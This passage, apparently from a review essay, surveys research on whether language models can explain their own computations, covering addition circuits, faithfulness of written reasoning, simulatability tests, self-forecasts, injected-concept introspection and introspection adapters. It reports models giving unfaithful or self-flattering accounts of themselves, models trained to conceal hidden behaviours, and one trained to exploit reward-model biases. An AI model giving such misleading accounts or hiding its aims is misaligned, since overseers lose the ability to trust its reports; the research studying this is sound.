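Activity in the model's last layer varied smoothly with the carry potential, and the model's errors clustered where the potential was close to a whole number. If the true potential is 0.98 and the model's estimate is slightly too high, the model carries a 1 when it should carry nothing, making the digit too large by one. This would explain why so many of its mistakes are off by one. On this account, the network represents something like a carry, but as an approximate quantity rather than the separate 1 that children write above the next column. For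 the tens digit of 36 + 59, the potential would be 1.5, well away from a whole number, so this sum should be easy.

A network can also learn something closer to an explicit carry. In *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable*, Satariyan, Cousin and Biau (2026) trained a tiny network (4.8 million parameters) to multiply four-digit numbers without writing out any steps. Its best run got 89 percent of the answers right with spaces between the digits, but only 1 percent without them. They suggest that each space gives the network a place to work out the next digit without also having to represent another digit.

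At the space before each digit of the answer, the network's activity formed a ring, and position on the ring corresponded to the size of the carry. The researchers swapped this activity between problems with different carries but nearly always the same column sum. For one middle column, the digit changed to the one implied by the other carry in up to 84 percent of cases. The effect was weaker for some other columns, where the network seemed to compute the carry at a neighboring position first. The swap can't distinguish whether the activity represented the carry alone or the column's total including the carry, but the network was using the carry in either case.

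Satariyan and colleagues see no conflict with the studies of large models, because nothing in those models' training forced them to carry systematically. The studies also examine different networks and count different things as a carry. The explanation "I carried the 1" would be nearly true of the small multiplication network, a loose description of Qwen3-4B, and wrong about the main paths in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Researchers can't tell these cases apart by looking only at correct answers, but a network's mistakes can help, as they did with Qwen3-4B.

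### What a traced circuit can miss

Anthropic warns that its method captures only a fraction of the computation, even on short prompts, and that some of what it shows may be an artifact of the tools. Tracing a prompt of tens of words takes a person a few hours. The researchers published examples that the method had made understandable and acknowledge that it failed on many others, so the published examples may make the insides of models look tidier than they usually are.

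These limits matter more for claims about what a model doesn't do than for claims about what it does. The suppression experiments are good evidence that the two paths contribute to the answer 95. They can't show that nothing else contributes, so Claude 3.5 Haiku could contain a weak carrying step that the trace missed. Even then, the model's explanation would be seriously incomplete, because it left out the rough estimate of the answer's size, which the experiments show to be important.

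Swapping activity between problems has limits too. Some of Baeumel and colleagues' swaps failed to produce the intended answer, perhaps because they missed relevant neurons or because other parts of the network compensated. The groups of neurons they swapped were also large. In the smaller Llama model, the groups for all digits together contained about 60 percent of the neurons in an average layer studied. Saying that the model has a "units circuit" is therefore useful, but it simplifies a fairly messy arrangement.

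### When the written steps do the work

All these networks had to produce the answer without writing out any steps. When Satariyan and colleagues let their small network write out its steps, it reached 100 percent accuracy. They decided not to study that version because "there is nothing left to find inside the network". That is an exaggeration, since the network still has to produce each step. But written steps make it possible for the explanation "I carried the 1" to be true, because a model that writes down the carry before it works out the tens digit can read the carry from the text and use it.

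A model's written reasoning sometimes matches its internal computation and sometimes doesn't, and Anthropic describes an example of each. When Claude had to find the square root of 0.64, a trace of the network showed it computing the square root of 64, as its written reasoning implied. In another problem, Claude had to calculate the cosine of a large number, which it couldn't easily do, and then multiply by 5. The user suggested that the final answer was 4, and Claude wrote that the cosine was 0.8, which is 4 divided by 5. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, the cosine it reported changed to fit. Claude had derived the cosine from the suggested answer, even though it presented the cosine as a step toward that answer.

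A written method is faithful to the mechanism only if the later steps depend on the earlier ones. Dalton (2026) tested this for column addition in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*. The study used three versions of Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, an open model, from successive stages of post-training. The first was trained on example answers, the second also on preferences between answers, and the final version also on problems with checkable answers.

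In a typical solution, the model first writes that the tens column comes to 12, so the digit is 2 with a carry of 1. It then writes that the hundreds column is 2 + 4 + 1. Dalton blocked the model from looking back at chosen statements while it continued writing, and counted how often the digit in the relevant column changed. The count included only sums that the model normally got right.

Blocking only the statement that used the carry did little more damage than blocking a random statement. The model could still see the carry in the previous statement, so this result alone doesn't show that the written carry was unused. When Dalton blocked both statements, the final version of the model changed the digit significantly more often than when a random pair was blocked. The first version showed a similar increase, but it was too uncertain to count.

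This is reasonable evidence that the final version was using the carry it had written down. Dalton is cautious because blocking both statements also disturbed other digits and sometimes prevented the model from finishing. Some of the damage may have come from general disruption of the text rather than the missing carry. Dalton also could not establish that the effect was larger in the final version than in the first.

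Dalton also gave each version the steps that the others had written. All three got more sums right with the final version's steps than with the earlier versions' steps. Counting only sums it finished both ways, the final version was 6.2 percentage points more accurate when it wrote out its steps than when it gave only the answer. So the written steps were useful, though a model given another version's steps may sometimes just copy the answer from them.

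Dalton found it much harder to establish how the model represents the carry internally. A simple classifier could read carries from the network's activity in both versions tested, the first and the final one. But when Dalton changed that activity to represent a different carry, the model almost never gave the answer that the new carry implied. One method succeeded in none of 64 sums, and another in at most 8. The carry may be spread across the network in a way that these methods can't alter cleanly, so the failure doesn't show that the model ignores it. Researchers can thus find information inside a model without being able to show that the model uses it.

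The written steps are easier to test because an experimenter can see where the carry is and hide it. They also support a self-explanation much better than an answer given all at once does. If a model's later explanation of a column addition includes carrying the 1, anyone can check that against the text. But the text doesn't show how the network computes each of the smallest steps, such as getting 15 from 6 + 9.

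## Does the explanation tell an observer more than a general account would?

People who read a model's explanation mostly want to know what the model will do next time, and few of them can trace its circuits or hide parts of its text to see what happens. If a model's explanation for rejecting a loan application is a missed payment, a reader who believes it will expect the same application to succeed without the missed payment.

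Simulatability is how much an explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do on new inputs. Measuring it is a bit like having people who learned an artificial grammar write instructions for others, except that the observer has to predict the model's answers, including its mistakes. The explanation also has to help the observer predict better than common sense alone would. An observer can already guess that a missed payment counts against an applicant, so an explanation that includes this may be correct without improving the observer's predictions.

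### Predicting the answer to a slightly different case

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* measured simulatability for 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. In most of the tests, a model read a description of a person, answered a yes-or-no question about them and explained its answer. For example, it judged whether a patient has heart disease or whether an employee will soon quit. The researchers then paired the description with a real case from the same dataset that differed in one or two details, such as the patient's age. They collected 7,000 such pairs from seven datasets, one of which consisted of moral dilemmas.

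Five models served as observers. They saw the original case, the first model's answer and the altered case, and predicted how the first model would answer the altered case. They did this once without the explanation and once with it. The researchers called their measure Normalized Simulatability Gain:

NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

For GPT-5.2, the observers predicted correctly 72.5 percent of the time without explanations and 82.05 percent with them. The gain is 0.0955/0.275, or about 35 percent, so the explanations removed about a third of the observers' errors. A gain of 100 percent would mean perfect prediction, and a negative gain would mean that the explanations made predictions worse.

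All 18 models scored above zero, from 11 to 37 percent. Very small models did badly, but beyond a modest size, larger models had no clear advantage. A version of Gemma 3 with only 4 billion parameters scored highest. Even a perfect explanation couldn't reach 100 percent if the model sometimes changes its answer to the same question. For Qwen3-32B, an observer who knew the model's most common answer to every question would have scored 78 percent, compared with 36 percent for its explanations.

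The score also depends on the observers. Without explanations, they wrongly predicted that a changed detail would change the answer in 17 to 39 percent of the cases where the answer stayed the same. Explanations reduced that to 12 to 20 percent. The two strongest observers made fewer of these mistakes to begin with, and explanations improved their overall accuracy by only about 5 percentage points, compared with 11 or 12 for the others.

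### Borrowing another model's explanation

To test whether any sensible argument for the original answer would have helped the observers as much, the researchers replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The observers did worse with the replacements for all five model families. The difference was largest for the GPT-5 models, which scored 35.9 percent with their own explanations and 31.7 percent with replacements. It was smallest for Gemma 3, which scored 35.0 and 33.2 percent.

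In one case, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would quit. GPT-5.2 emphasized that the employee had joined recently, while Claude mentioned low pay, a junior position, age and education. In the altered case, the employee had worked there longer and had more education. All five observers predicted GPT-5.2's new answer correctly when given its own explanation, and all five got it wrong when given Claude's.

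The researchers conclude that models have privileged access to their own decisions. This is possible, but the comparison doesn't establish it, because the borrowed explanations came only from unrelated models rather than nearly identical ones like those Song and colleagues used. If GPT-5.2 has learned that new employees tend to quit, that belief will influence both its prediction and the reason it gives when asked, without the model needing to observe its own decision.

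The models that supplied the borrowed explanations were explaining their own answers, not trying to describe GPT-5.2, and they hadn't studied its other judgments. The observers in Morris and colleagues' study of home choices had a much better chance.

Models' own explanations helped only slightly more than borrowed ones, which provided 88 to 95 percent as much gain. For the GPT-5 models, the difference was about one correct prediction per hundred.

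The researchers call an explanation "highly misleading" if all five observers make the wrong prediction after reading it. Between 5 and 15 percent of explanations met this definition. The term slightly overstates the problem, because the count includes cases that the observers would have got wrong anyway.

In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a car should continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, citing a principle of "not taking active measures". When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve, which again killed the men. The principle can't explain both choices, but a preference for saving women could.

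Explanations helped observers least with moral dilemmas, where the average gain was 6 percent, compared with 43 percent for diagnosing diabetes. For Gemma 3 12B, explanations of its moral choices made the observers' predictions worse, with a gain of −30 percent.

### Asking models how often they misbehave

A model can also describe its behavior in advance. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) asked models to forecast how often they would do certain things in different situations. For example, a model had to forecast, for each subject, such as law or biology, how often it would abandon a correct exam answer when the user insisted that a different one was right.

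The study used nine evaluations of this kind, on topics including demographic bias, cheating for points, lying under pressure, and breaking an airline's booking rules. It had twelve model entries. Six were small or mid-sized models, and the other six were Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each tested with and without reasoning.

Blandfort and Pawar scored the forecasts mainly by their correlation with the measured rates. Suppose a model gives in on 10 percent of math questions, 30 percent of history questions and 50 percent of law questions. If it forecasts 5, 15 and 25 percent, the correlation is perfect even though every forecast is half the true rate. The correlation therefore shows whether a model can predict where it is most likely to misbehave, but not whether it can predict how often.

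| Information provided | Source of the forecast | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the situation | The model, about itself | 0.04 |
| Description of the situation | The model, about AI agents in general | 0.16 |
| The model's record in other situations | The model, about itself | 0.19 |
| The model's record in other situations | A different model acting as an analyst | 0.28 |
| The exact test items | The model, about itself | 0.24 |
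| The exact test items | The model, about AI agents in general | 0.28 |
| The exact test items | Other models, about themselves (averaged) | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behavior | Average, without asking any model | 0.53 |

Models forecast their own behavior more accurately when they had more information, but no more accurately when asked about themselves than when asked about AI agents in general. The small difference between 0.24 and 0.28 could easily be due to chance. Nisbett and Wilson proposed this kind of comparison for people, with an outside observer's common sense in the role that "AI agents in general" plays here.

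The figure of 0.35 for other models is less damning than it looks, because it comes from an average of several noisy forecasts, which is usually better than a single forecast. For example, if six models' forecasts each correlate at 0.25 with another model's behavior and at 0.5 with one another, their average will correlate with that behavior at about 0.33. It is fairer to compare individual models, whose forecasts correlated on average at 0.27 with their own behavior and at 0.25 with another model's.

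Similar behavior across models doesn't explain these shortcomings. Blandfort and Pawar estimated how much of the reliable variation in behavior was specific to each model. The share was about 97 percent for breaking the airline's rules, but only about 4 percent for accuracy on exam questions, where a model had little to report that was particular to itself. These figures are upper limits on what a model could report, since it may have quirks it cannot detect.

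### Denial instead of an estimate

Many models' answers about themselves weren't really forecasts. Llama 3.3 70B's answer was that it would never give in to a user on any subject, which doesn't help an observer predict where it is most likely to do so. In a follow-up with six of the models, 72 percent of their forecasts about themselves were exactly zero, compared with 49 percent of their forecasts about AI agents in general. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that "Would you do this?" prompts a statement of policy, such as "I would not", while the general question prompts an estimate.

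Models also made more favorable forecasts for themselves than for AI agents in general. The rates of harmful behavior they forecast were on average 15 percentage points lower for themselves, and still 9 points lower when they could see the exact test items. Their forecasts of accuracy on exam questions were higher for themselves.

This might mean that the models have knowledge about themselves that they don't reveal when asked directly. Blandfort and Pawar tested this with a method from surveys on embarrassing subjects, in which the model gives only the number of behaviors on a list that it would engage in, not which ones. Researchers can work out the rate for a sensitive behavior by comparing answers to lists with and without it. Across four evaluations, these rates did not correlate with the models' behavior. Showing the models the exact items and asking about AI agents in general removed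 much of the flattery from their forecasts, but didn't make the forecasts more accurate. So the models do leave something out when asked directly, but it is apparently general knowledge about AI rather than about themselves.

### Why the two studies seem to disagree

The two studies agree more than their titles suggest. Both found that a model's statements about itself were useful, but that most of this usefulness didn't depend on the model describing itself. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* found a small advantage for a model's own explanations, and Blandfort and Pawar found a tiny one for its own forecasts. The studies also used different controls. Observers in the first never received a general account of how AI models judge such cases, which might have helped them as much as a model's own explanation.

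The tasks were also very different. A model that has just predicted that an employee will quit has the case and its answer in context, and only has to name the details that mattered. The observer then applies that explanation to a nearly identical case. To forecast how often it will give in about law, a model has to predict the outcomes of many different conversations. Some of Blandfort and Pawar's evaluations involved dozens of steps, and even the exact test items showed only how such a conversation began.

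Explanations became less useful as the altered cases differed from the original in more details. We would expect this if an explanation describes what mattered in one case rather than how the model decides in general. Models may also have learned to present themselves favorably when asked whether they would lie, a bias that is less likely when they explain a diagnosis. Together, these differences could account for most of the disagreement, although no study has varied them one at a time.

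Someone who has to rely on a model's word should therefore trust "I predicted that she would quit because she joined recently" more than "I would never give in to a user". Even the first statement is mainly useful for cases involving similar employees, and another model might have given nearly as good a reason.

### Predicting the next answer

The idea that models have privileged knowledge of their own behavior draws heavily on an earlier experiment in *Looking Inward* (2024). Binder, Chua and colleagues trained models to predict features of their own answers to hypothetical prompts. A model predicted these features better than a different model that had the same information about the first model's behavior. According to Comsa and Shanahan, the advantage was small and held only for short tasks.

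The main rival explanation, which Singh and colleagues mention, is self-simulation. To predict the second word of its answer, the model could start working out the answer internally and report that word, without learning anything about why it gives that answer.

Blandfort and Pawar repeated this kind of training with four models, using 30,000 examples. Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy at predicting features of its next answer rose from 46 to 74 percent. But its forecasts of its own tendencies, based on a description of the situation, hardly improved (the correlation went from 0.18 to 0.19). The other three models showed much the same pattern. Models can therefore learn to predict what they are about to say without learning how they usually behave.

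Training directly on a record of the model's own behavior worked better, but only for the kind of behavior in the record. One experiment looked at models' tendency to say yes, measured by how much more often they endorse something when that requires answering "yes" rather than "no". After training, Qwen2.5-72B's forecasts for new kinds of questions correlated with its behavior at 0.85, up from 0.76. But training also changed its behavior. The forecasts correlated more strongly, at 0.95, with how it had behaved before training, so it was partly describing its old behavior.

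### Detecting an injected concept

Other experiments test whether a model can report what is happening inside it as it answers. In Lindsey's method, experimenters add a vector representing a concept, such as poetry, to the model's internal activity. They tell the model that a researcher may have injected a thought, and ask whether it notices one. An observer can't tell from the text of the conversation whether a vector was added.

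*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* reports that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 noticed an injection about 20 percent of the time and almost never reported one that hadn't occurred. After an injection of poetry, a model replied that the thought seemed to be about "language itself, or perhaps poetry". Macar, who worked on that study, says the ability is absent after pre-training and emerges during post-training.

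Naming the concept is weaker evidence than detecting the injection, because the injection itself can make a model talk about the concept, as with the bread vector. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, found that large open models could detect that something was wrong but did not reliably identify the concept, and tended to make up common, concrete ones instead.

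Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, found that a model can hold more information about a concept injected into it than it reports. They injected concepts into an open model with 32 billion parameters while it processed the first part of a conversation. They stopped the injection before asking about the concepts, so any effect had to come from what the model had stored about the earlier text. They then gave it a list of nine concepts and looked at which one its late layers favored. Under the best conditions, these layers identified programming almost every time and death 89 percent of the time, but never cats or bread. Much of this information faded in the last few layers, before it could affect the answer.

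Whether the model reported an injection depended heavily on the prompt. When the researchers asked without any explanation, an injection raised the probability of "yes" from 0.2 to 0.3 percent. After the model read a document explaining how it might be able to notice an injection, an injection raised the probability from 0.8 to 39.9 percent. But in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, adding the document cut accuracy from 75 to 38 percent.

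Injections also changed the 32-billion-parameter model's answers to some tricky factual questions, such as whether snakes have eyelids. In several conditions, these answers shifted more than the answers about injected thoughts did. The injection may have made the model more willing to say yes whenever it was unsure. That makes a "yes" harder to interpret, though it doesn't explain how the model's internal activity could identify particular concepts.

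### The "Reality Check"

In May 2026, Singh and colleagues argued that models in these experiments might be reacting to anything unusual. They added a condition in which they told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept, but did not change its internal activity. Two open models that had detected injections fairly well often reported an injected thought in this condition too. The researchers then had the models choose between "an injected thought", "a manipulation of the text" and "nothing". Llama 3.1 70B did about as well as chance, usually choosing an injected thought, and Qwen3-32B mostly chose "nothing".

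This is good evidence that these models can't tell where an unusual state came from, but it doesn't show that they can't detect the state. A dizzy person can report the dizziness without knowing whether it comes from an ear infection or a fairground ride, and Singh and colleagues accept that a system could monitor its states without knowing their source. They also couldn't test the Claude models that Lindsey had used. They conclude that current experiments don't establish introspection, without claiming that models lack it.

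Singh and colleagues also reexamined experiments in which models learn to predict labels based on their own internal activity. In one, the model reads short statements about people's actions, each labeled according to the internal activity it triggers, and then labels new statements. Simple classifiers that received only the words predicted one set of these labels at least as well as the model did, so the model could have learned a pattern in the statements rather than drawing on its internal activity.

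The researchers made another set of labels unrelated to the statements' meaning, and the model's accuracy fell almost to what it would get by always choosing the more common label. These labels still depended on the model's internal activity, but they may have been harder to learn for other reasons.

### What should count as introspection?

Comsa and Shanahan call a model's report introspective if it accurately describes an internal state and a causal process connects the state to the report. A model's correct judgment of its own temperature setting counts, but Gemini's explanation of how it wrote a poem about elephants doesn't. That explanation included having "read the poem aloud several times", which was probably an imitation of human writers. Zakharova, in *Missing the Subject*, objects that introspection requires a subject that persists over time, and that the definition would include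 ordinary self-regulation in many systems that clearly don't introspect. She also argues that someone who introspects can't wonder whose state they have found, whereas a wild sentence about elephants could, from the model's position, have been written by another model. This last argument is a good reason not to treat the temperature report as a special kind of self-knowledge. But an account of how a model adds can be useful even if the model has no persisting self, as long as the account is true and depends on how the model adds.

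### Noticing a state and explaining a skill

Even if models could reliably name injected concepts, this wouldn't show that Claude can explain how it adds 36 and 59. An injected concept is a single strong pattern that usually has a familiar name, and the experimenter asks about it while it is still active or has left traces in the conversation. Claude's method of adding is in its weights, and each sum uses only part of it. To describe the method, Claude would have to detect both the rough estimate and the last-digit calculation, recognize that it combines them in other sums too, and find words for a procedure that people rarely describe. Being able to notice something unusual wouldn't help, because nothing unusual happens when Claude adds.

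Blandfort and Pawar suggest a similar reason why predicting one answer differs from forecasting a tendency. The internal activity that produces an answer already contains information about that answer, so training only has to connect this information to the model's report. A tendency across many situations exists in the weights as a way of responding, and may not appear as a fact in any single computation. On this account, training can teach a model facts about its tendencies, but these facts would be separate from the tendencies and wouldn't extend to new kinds of behavior. This is a hypothesis, since Blandfort and Pawar didn't look inside the models.

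A model can sometimes overcome this obstacle, since one learned to report Prometheus's hotel preferences, which also affect many different choices. But Claude would have to explain its addition without a name for the method or a list of its parts.

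## Training a model to put what it learned into words

If models can't reliably describe a skill they have learned, developers can try to train them to do so. Plunkett and colleagues' models reported their decision weights more accurately after training on correct reports, and Blandfort and Pawar's models improved after training on records of their own behavior. In both cases, the researchers already had correct answers of the same kind for the same model. Such training would be more useful if researchers could use models they understand to teach accurate reporting to models nobody understands.

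### One adapter for many models

Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, tried this with a method they call Diff Interpretation Tuning. A "diff" is the change that fine-tuning makes to a model's weights. The method has three steps:

1. The researchers fine-tuned thousands of copies of one model. Each copy learned to bring up a different topic, such as basketball, but only when a message began with a secret code.
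2. They trained one further adapter, which all the copies shared. With this adapter attached, each copy had to answer the question "What topic were you trained on?" with its own topic.
3. They attached the adapter to new copies, whose topics had not come up in its training, and asked the same question.

Training minimizes this quantity:

loss(A) = − average over copies i of log P(yᵢ | q, M + Δᵢ + A)

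Here M is the original model, Δᵢ is the weight change that gives copy i its topic, A is the shared adapter, q is the question and yᵢ is the correct answer. Training changes only A. If the basketball copy gives the answer "basketball" a probability of 10 percent, that copy adds 2.3 to the total. At 90 percent, it adds 0.1. The question and the adapter are the same for every copy, so a correct answer about a new copy has to come from that copy's own weight change.

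Goel and colleagues trained the adapter on 4,660 copies and tested it on another 100. A second model scored the answers from 1 to 5 for similarity to the true topic. Answers from copies of Qwen3-4B averaged 4.76 with the adapter and 1.21 without it.

Despite these scores, the topic adapter had learned to report only one kind of fact. A second adapter, trained to report the headline behind a set of news stories, had the same limit. It scored 4.22 on new sets of stories but only 1.22 on topics, while the topic adapter scored only 1.25 on headlines.

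The method also failed to reveal the secret codes. Even an adapter trained specifically to report them got none of 100 right. Goel and colleagues suggest that a model can reveal its topic by starting to do what it has learned to do, whereas to name the code it must work backward from a mechanism that detects it. They compare this to a program that stores a password in scrambled form. It's easy to see what the program prints when the password is correct, but hard to work out the password.

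If they are right about the topics, the adapter may just trigger the hidden behavior in a form that answers the question. A model that is ready to talk about basketball can answer "basketball" without noticing this about itself. The effect of the steering vectors that push a model toward both risky choices and the word "risk" could be explained the same way.

### Introspection adapters

Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) extended the method to larger models and a much wider range of behaviors in *Introspection Adapters*. One of their fine-tuned models brought up tidal pools whatever the subject, another added errors when a user asked it to fix spelling, and another always chose the cheapest home. For rules like the last one, the researchers rewrote the training examples so that none of them stated the rule.

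The main adapter was trained on nearly 600 fine-tuned versions of Llama 3.3 70B. The training objective was the same as before, but each model got many differently worded questions, such as whether it had any unusual habits.

Shenoy and colleagues added a second stage to discourage invented answers. They held back a tenth of the models, had the adapter describe them, and used another model to score each description from 1 to 10. They then trained the adapter to prefer descriptions that scored at least 7 over ones that scored at least two points lower. They also trained it to prefer each model's true description over descriptions of unrelated behaviors. This stage substantially improved accuracy.

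They tested the introspection adapter on AuditBench, a set of 56 models that each have one of 14 worrying behaviors, such as subtly promoting Russia's geopolitical interests. The models' developers also trained them not to disclose these behaviors. An AI agent investigates each model and makes ten guesses about its hidden behavior. At least one guess was right in 59 percent of runs with the introspection adapter, compared with 53 percent with the next-best tool. Ten guesses is a lot when there are only 14 behaviors, but the agent also got ten with the other tools.

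The adapter produced at least one correct description for 50 of the 56 models. It also produced descriptions of behaviors the models didn't have, and these behaviors often came from its training examples. An investigator may be able to rule out these false leads by questioning the model further, but someone who has only the descriptions can't.

The adapter helped larger models more. On new behaviors of the kinds used in training, accuracy with the adapter rose from 37.7 percent for a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters to 77.3 percent for one with 14 billion. Without it, accuracy was below 10 percent at every size. The grading was fairly lenient. For a model that withholds information from users who might harm animals, the grading instructions accept the answer that it mentions animal welfare in every conversation, which is a quite different habit. The 77.3 percent therefore shows that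 models could name roughly the right area, but someone relying on some of those answers would still predict the model's behavior badly.

More varied training helped mainly with familiar kinds of behavior. Shenoy and colleagues' adapters for the 14-billion-parameter model correctly described 20.5 percent of new behaviors from the training categories when trained on one category, and 64.4 percent when trained on seven. On AuditBench, the rate of correct descriptions rose from 1.9 to 10.0 percent with five categories and then stopped improving.

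Another test used a model that researchers had trained to exploit the biases of a reward model, a program that scores answers during post-training. This training had given it dozens of habits. Over 100 general questions, the model reported 16 of 52 habits with the adapter and 2 without it. It had developed one of the 16 without direct training. But it never reported the hidden aim behind all these habits, which was to get high scores from the reward model.

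This is perhaps unsurprising, since the adapter's training had asked for one behavior per model and never for what connects several.

An adapter would also have to work on skills the model had before the adapter was trained, such as Claude's addition. Shenoy and colleagues studied something similar. They started with models that already had a hidden behavior, then trained the adapter on further fine-tuned versions of them without ever mentioning that behavior. The models reported it in 8 and 10 percent of answers for the two behaviors tested, compared with 22 and 26 percent when the behavior came from fine-tuning after the adapter's training. Without an adapter, the models never reported it. So the method works to some extent on older behaviors, though even these were installed by fine-tuning. When the researchers attached the adapter to the ordinary Llama model, many of the behaviors it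 reported were made up.

### Does the adapter supply the knowledge?

Shenoy and colleagues think their adapter brings out knowledge the models already have. Their best evidence is that even very small adapters help. Adding one fixed vector to a single layer of the 14-billion-parameter model made correct reports 2.38 times as common. The vector is the same for every fine-tuned model, so it can't contain the individual answers. A rank-1 adapter in one layer achieved 69 percent of the full adapter's performance.

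These small adapters worked best around the middle of the network and worse in later layers, perhaps because too few layers then remain to turn the information into words. Atkinson and colleagues' models likewise reported their preferences well only when training changed fairly early layers.

This evidence shows that the fine-tuned model contains the information and that it is fairly easy to extract, but not that the model used it to produce its behavior. Fine-tuning a model on conversations about car repairs may leave traces of cars throughout its activity, and an adapter could learn to report those traces even if they had little effect on the model's advice. Shenoy and colleagues tried to remove such cues from the training data, but they don't claim that their method produces introspection in the strict sense.

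### Changes that nobody chose

In all these experiments, researchers picked a behavior and then trained a model to have it. Developers more often want to know about side effects, for example whether training a model on customer-service conversations has made it more willing to help with fraud. *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) examines such changes in 213 fine-tuned models that other people had published online.

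The researchers gave each model 1,523 harmful requests in 13 categories, such as cyberattacks and privacy violations. Another model scored how harmfully each answer complied, from 1 (least) to 5 (most). If the original model averaged 1.5 on cyberattacks and the fine-tuned one averaged 2.3, fine-tuning had raised the risk score by 0.8. The researchers then trained adapters to report these changes in nine of the categories.

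They also designed a new type of adapter. An ordinary introspection adapter adds its own correction alongside the one from fine-tuning. The new type receives two inputs at each layer, one from the original weights and one from the fine-tuning, so it can respond directly to what fine-tuning changed. The table shows how often each method correctly reported a change as safer, riskier or neither when both the model and the category were new.

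| Method | Qwen3-14B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the fine-tuned model | 22 | 32 |
| Always giving the most common answer from training | 48 | 51 |
| A simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity | 45 | 47 |
| Ordinary introspection adapter | 47 | 44 |
| New adapter | 56 | 52 |

Training clearly worked better than simply asking the model. But for Gemma, the new adapter did barely better than giving the same answer every time. On new categories for models that had been part of the training, the classifier beat the new adapter for Gemma and came close to it for Qwen.

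Because adapters can write a report and not just give a label, as a classifier does, Yoshida and colleagues also had models describe the changes in a few hundred words. They compared these descriptions with ones another model wrote after reading the actual answers. The adapters scored much higher than untrained models, and the new type scored highest. However, the adapters offer no clear advantage over an outside reading of the same activity for choosing between "safer" and "riskier".

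### Training on explanations of internal computations

The adapters so far describe behavior, or at most decision criteria. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, trained models on facts about their mechanisms, which the researchers had first established with other methods. The models learned to answer three types of question:

- What kind of text activates a particular internal feature? For a feature that responds to "Tokyo" and "Paris", the answer might be "city names".
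- How would the output change if someone replaced part of the model's activity? While the model completes "Paris is the capital of", an experimenter might insert activity from a sentence about Rome.
- How would the model's answer to a multiple-choice question change without a hint in the prompt?

For the last two questions, the researchers trained Qwen3-8B to explain its own computations and Llama 3.1 8B to explain Qwen's. An answer counted as correct only if it stated both whether the output would change and what it would become.

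| Question about Qwen3-8B | Trained Qwen | Trained Llama | Untrained Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of replacing activity | 64.0% | 54.1% | 5.0% |
| Effect of removing a hint | 83.4% | 58.1% | 8.9% |

The result for hints is encouraging because reasoning models often leave hints out of their explanations. Before training, Qwen predicted that its answer would change in only 8.6 percent of cases, although the researchers had chosen the questions so that roughly half the answers would change. But the trained model could succeed by simulating its own answers, which would let it predict a hint's effect without any information about how the hint produced it. Llama would be worse at predicting Qwen's answers this way, because the two models would sometimes answer differently.

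In an experiment by Li and colleagues, two close relatives of Llama 3.1 8B explained its features as well as it did. Llama 3.1 8B scored 76.2 out of 100, Llama 3 8B scored 77.0, and a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained to follow instructions scored 77.1. Qwen3-8B scored 70.3. Li and colleagues conclude that models have privileged access to their own computations, but these scores support a more modest conclusion. Song and colleagues similarly found that a model's grammar judgments predicted its twin's probabilities as well as its own.

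How well one model explains another seems to depend on how similarly the two represent things. The much larger Llama 3.1 70B scored only 63.9 when it had to learn from scratch how to read the smaller model's activity, but 74.1 after the researchers gave it a rough translation between the two. A model has an advantage in explaining itself because it needs no translation, but its close relatives have nearly the same advantage.

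This advantage is still useful in practice, because training a model on its own features took far fewer examples than training an unrelated model on them. Trained on less than one percent of the available features, Llama 3.1 8B reached about 70 to 90 percent of its final scores, depending on the measure.

The explanations also cover only small pieces of a computation. A model can state that one feature responds to numbers ending in 6 without explaining how it adds. To train a model to explain whole methods, researchers would need many networks whose methods they already understood. Such networks are much harder to make than models with known habits, because training a network to give correct sums doesn't determine how it will compute them.

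### Turning internal activity into text and back

Researchers at Anthropic found a way to train a model to describe internal activity without knowing the correct descriptions. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) describes their natural language autoencoders as two modified copies of the model under study. The first copy, the verbalizer, receives the model's activity at one point as a vector and writes a short text about it. The second copy, the reconstructor, sees only this text and tries to reproduce the vector. Both copies are rewarded when the reconstructed vector is close to the original.

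In symbols, which Munigety (2026) sets out in *From Correlation to Cause*, training minimizes

loss = average of ‖h − R(z)‖²

where h is the original vector, z is the text that the verbalizer writes about it, and R(z) is the reconstructor's vector. To judge the result, researchers compare this error with the error they would get by always guessing the average vector:

share recovered = 1 − (error of the reconstruction) / (error of guessing the average)

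For three Claude models, the reconstructor recovered a share of about 0.6 to 0.8 from the texts. The objective doesn't require readable English, so the researchers started the training with summaries Claude had written of the text before each point, and penalized the verbalizer for drifting far from that style.

These texts can reveal information that a model doesn't report. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) asked Qwen3-8B to judge the age of a blog's author, the period of a book and the native language of an essay writer. For almost every wording of the questions, the model did better when it read autoencoder texts about its own activity than when it read the document. Its activity apparently contained clues that it couldn't use when answering directly.

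Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, applied the method to the problem Goel and colleagues had studied. They subtracted the original model's activity from that of models that had learned to conceal a secret word, and gave the difference to the verbalizer. The resulting texts revealed the word for most of the models. The most informative activity came before the user's message, so the models didn't have to answer anything. The method was less effective at detecting broader misbehavior than the best existing ways of comparing models.

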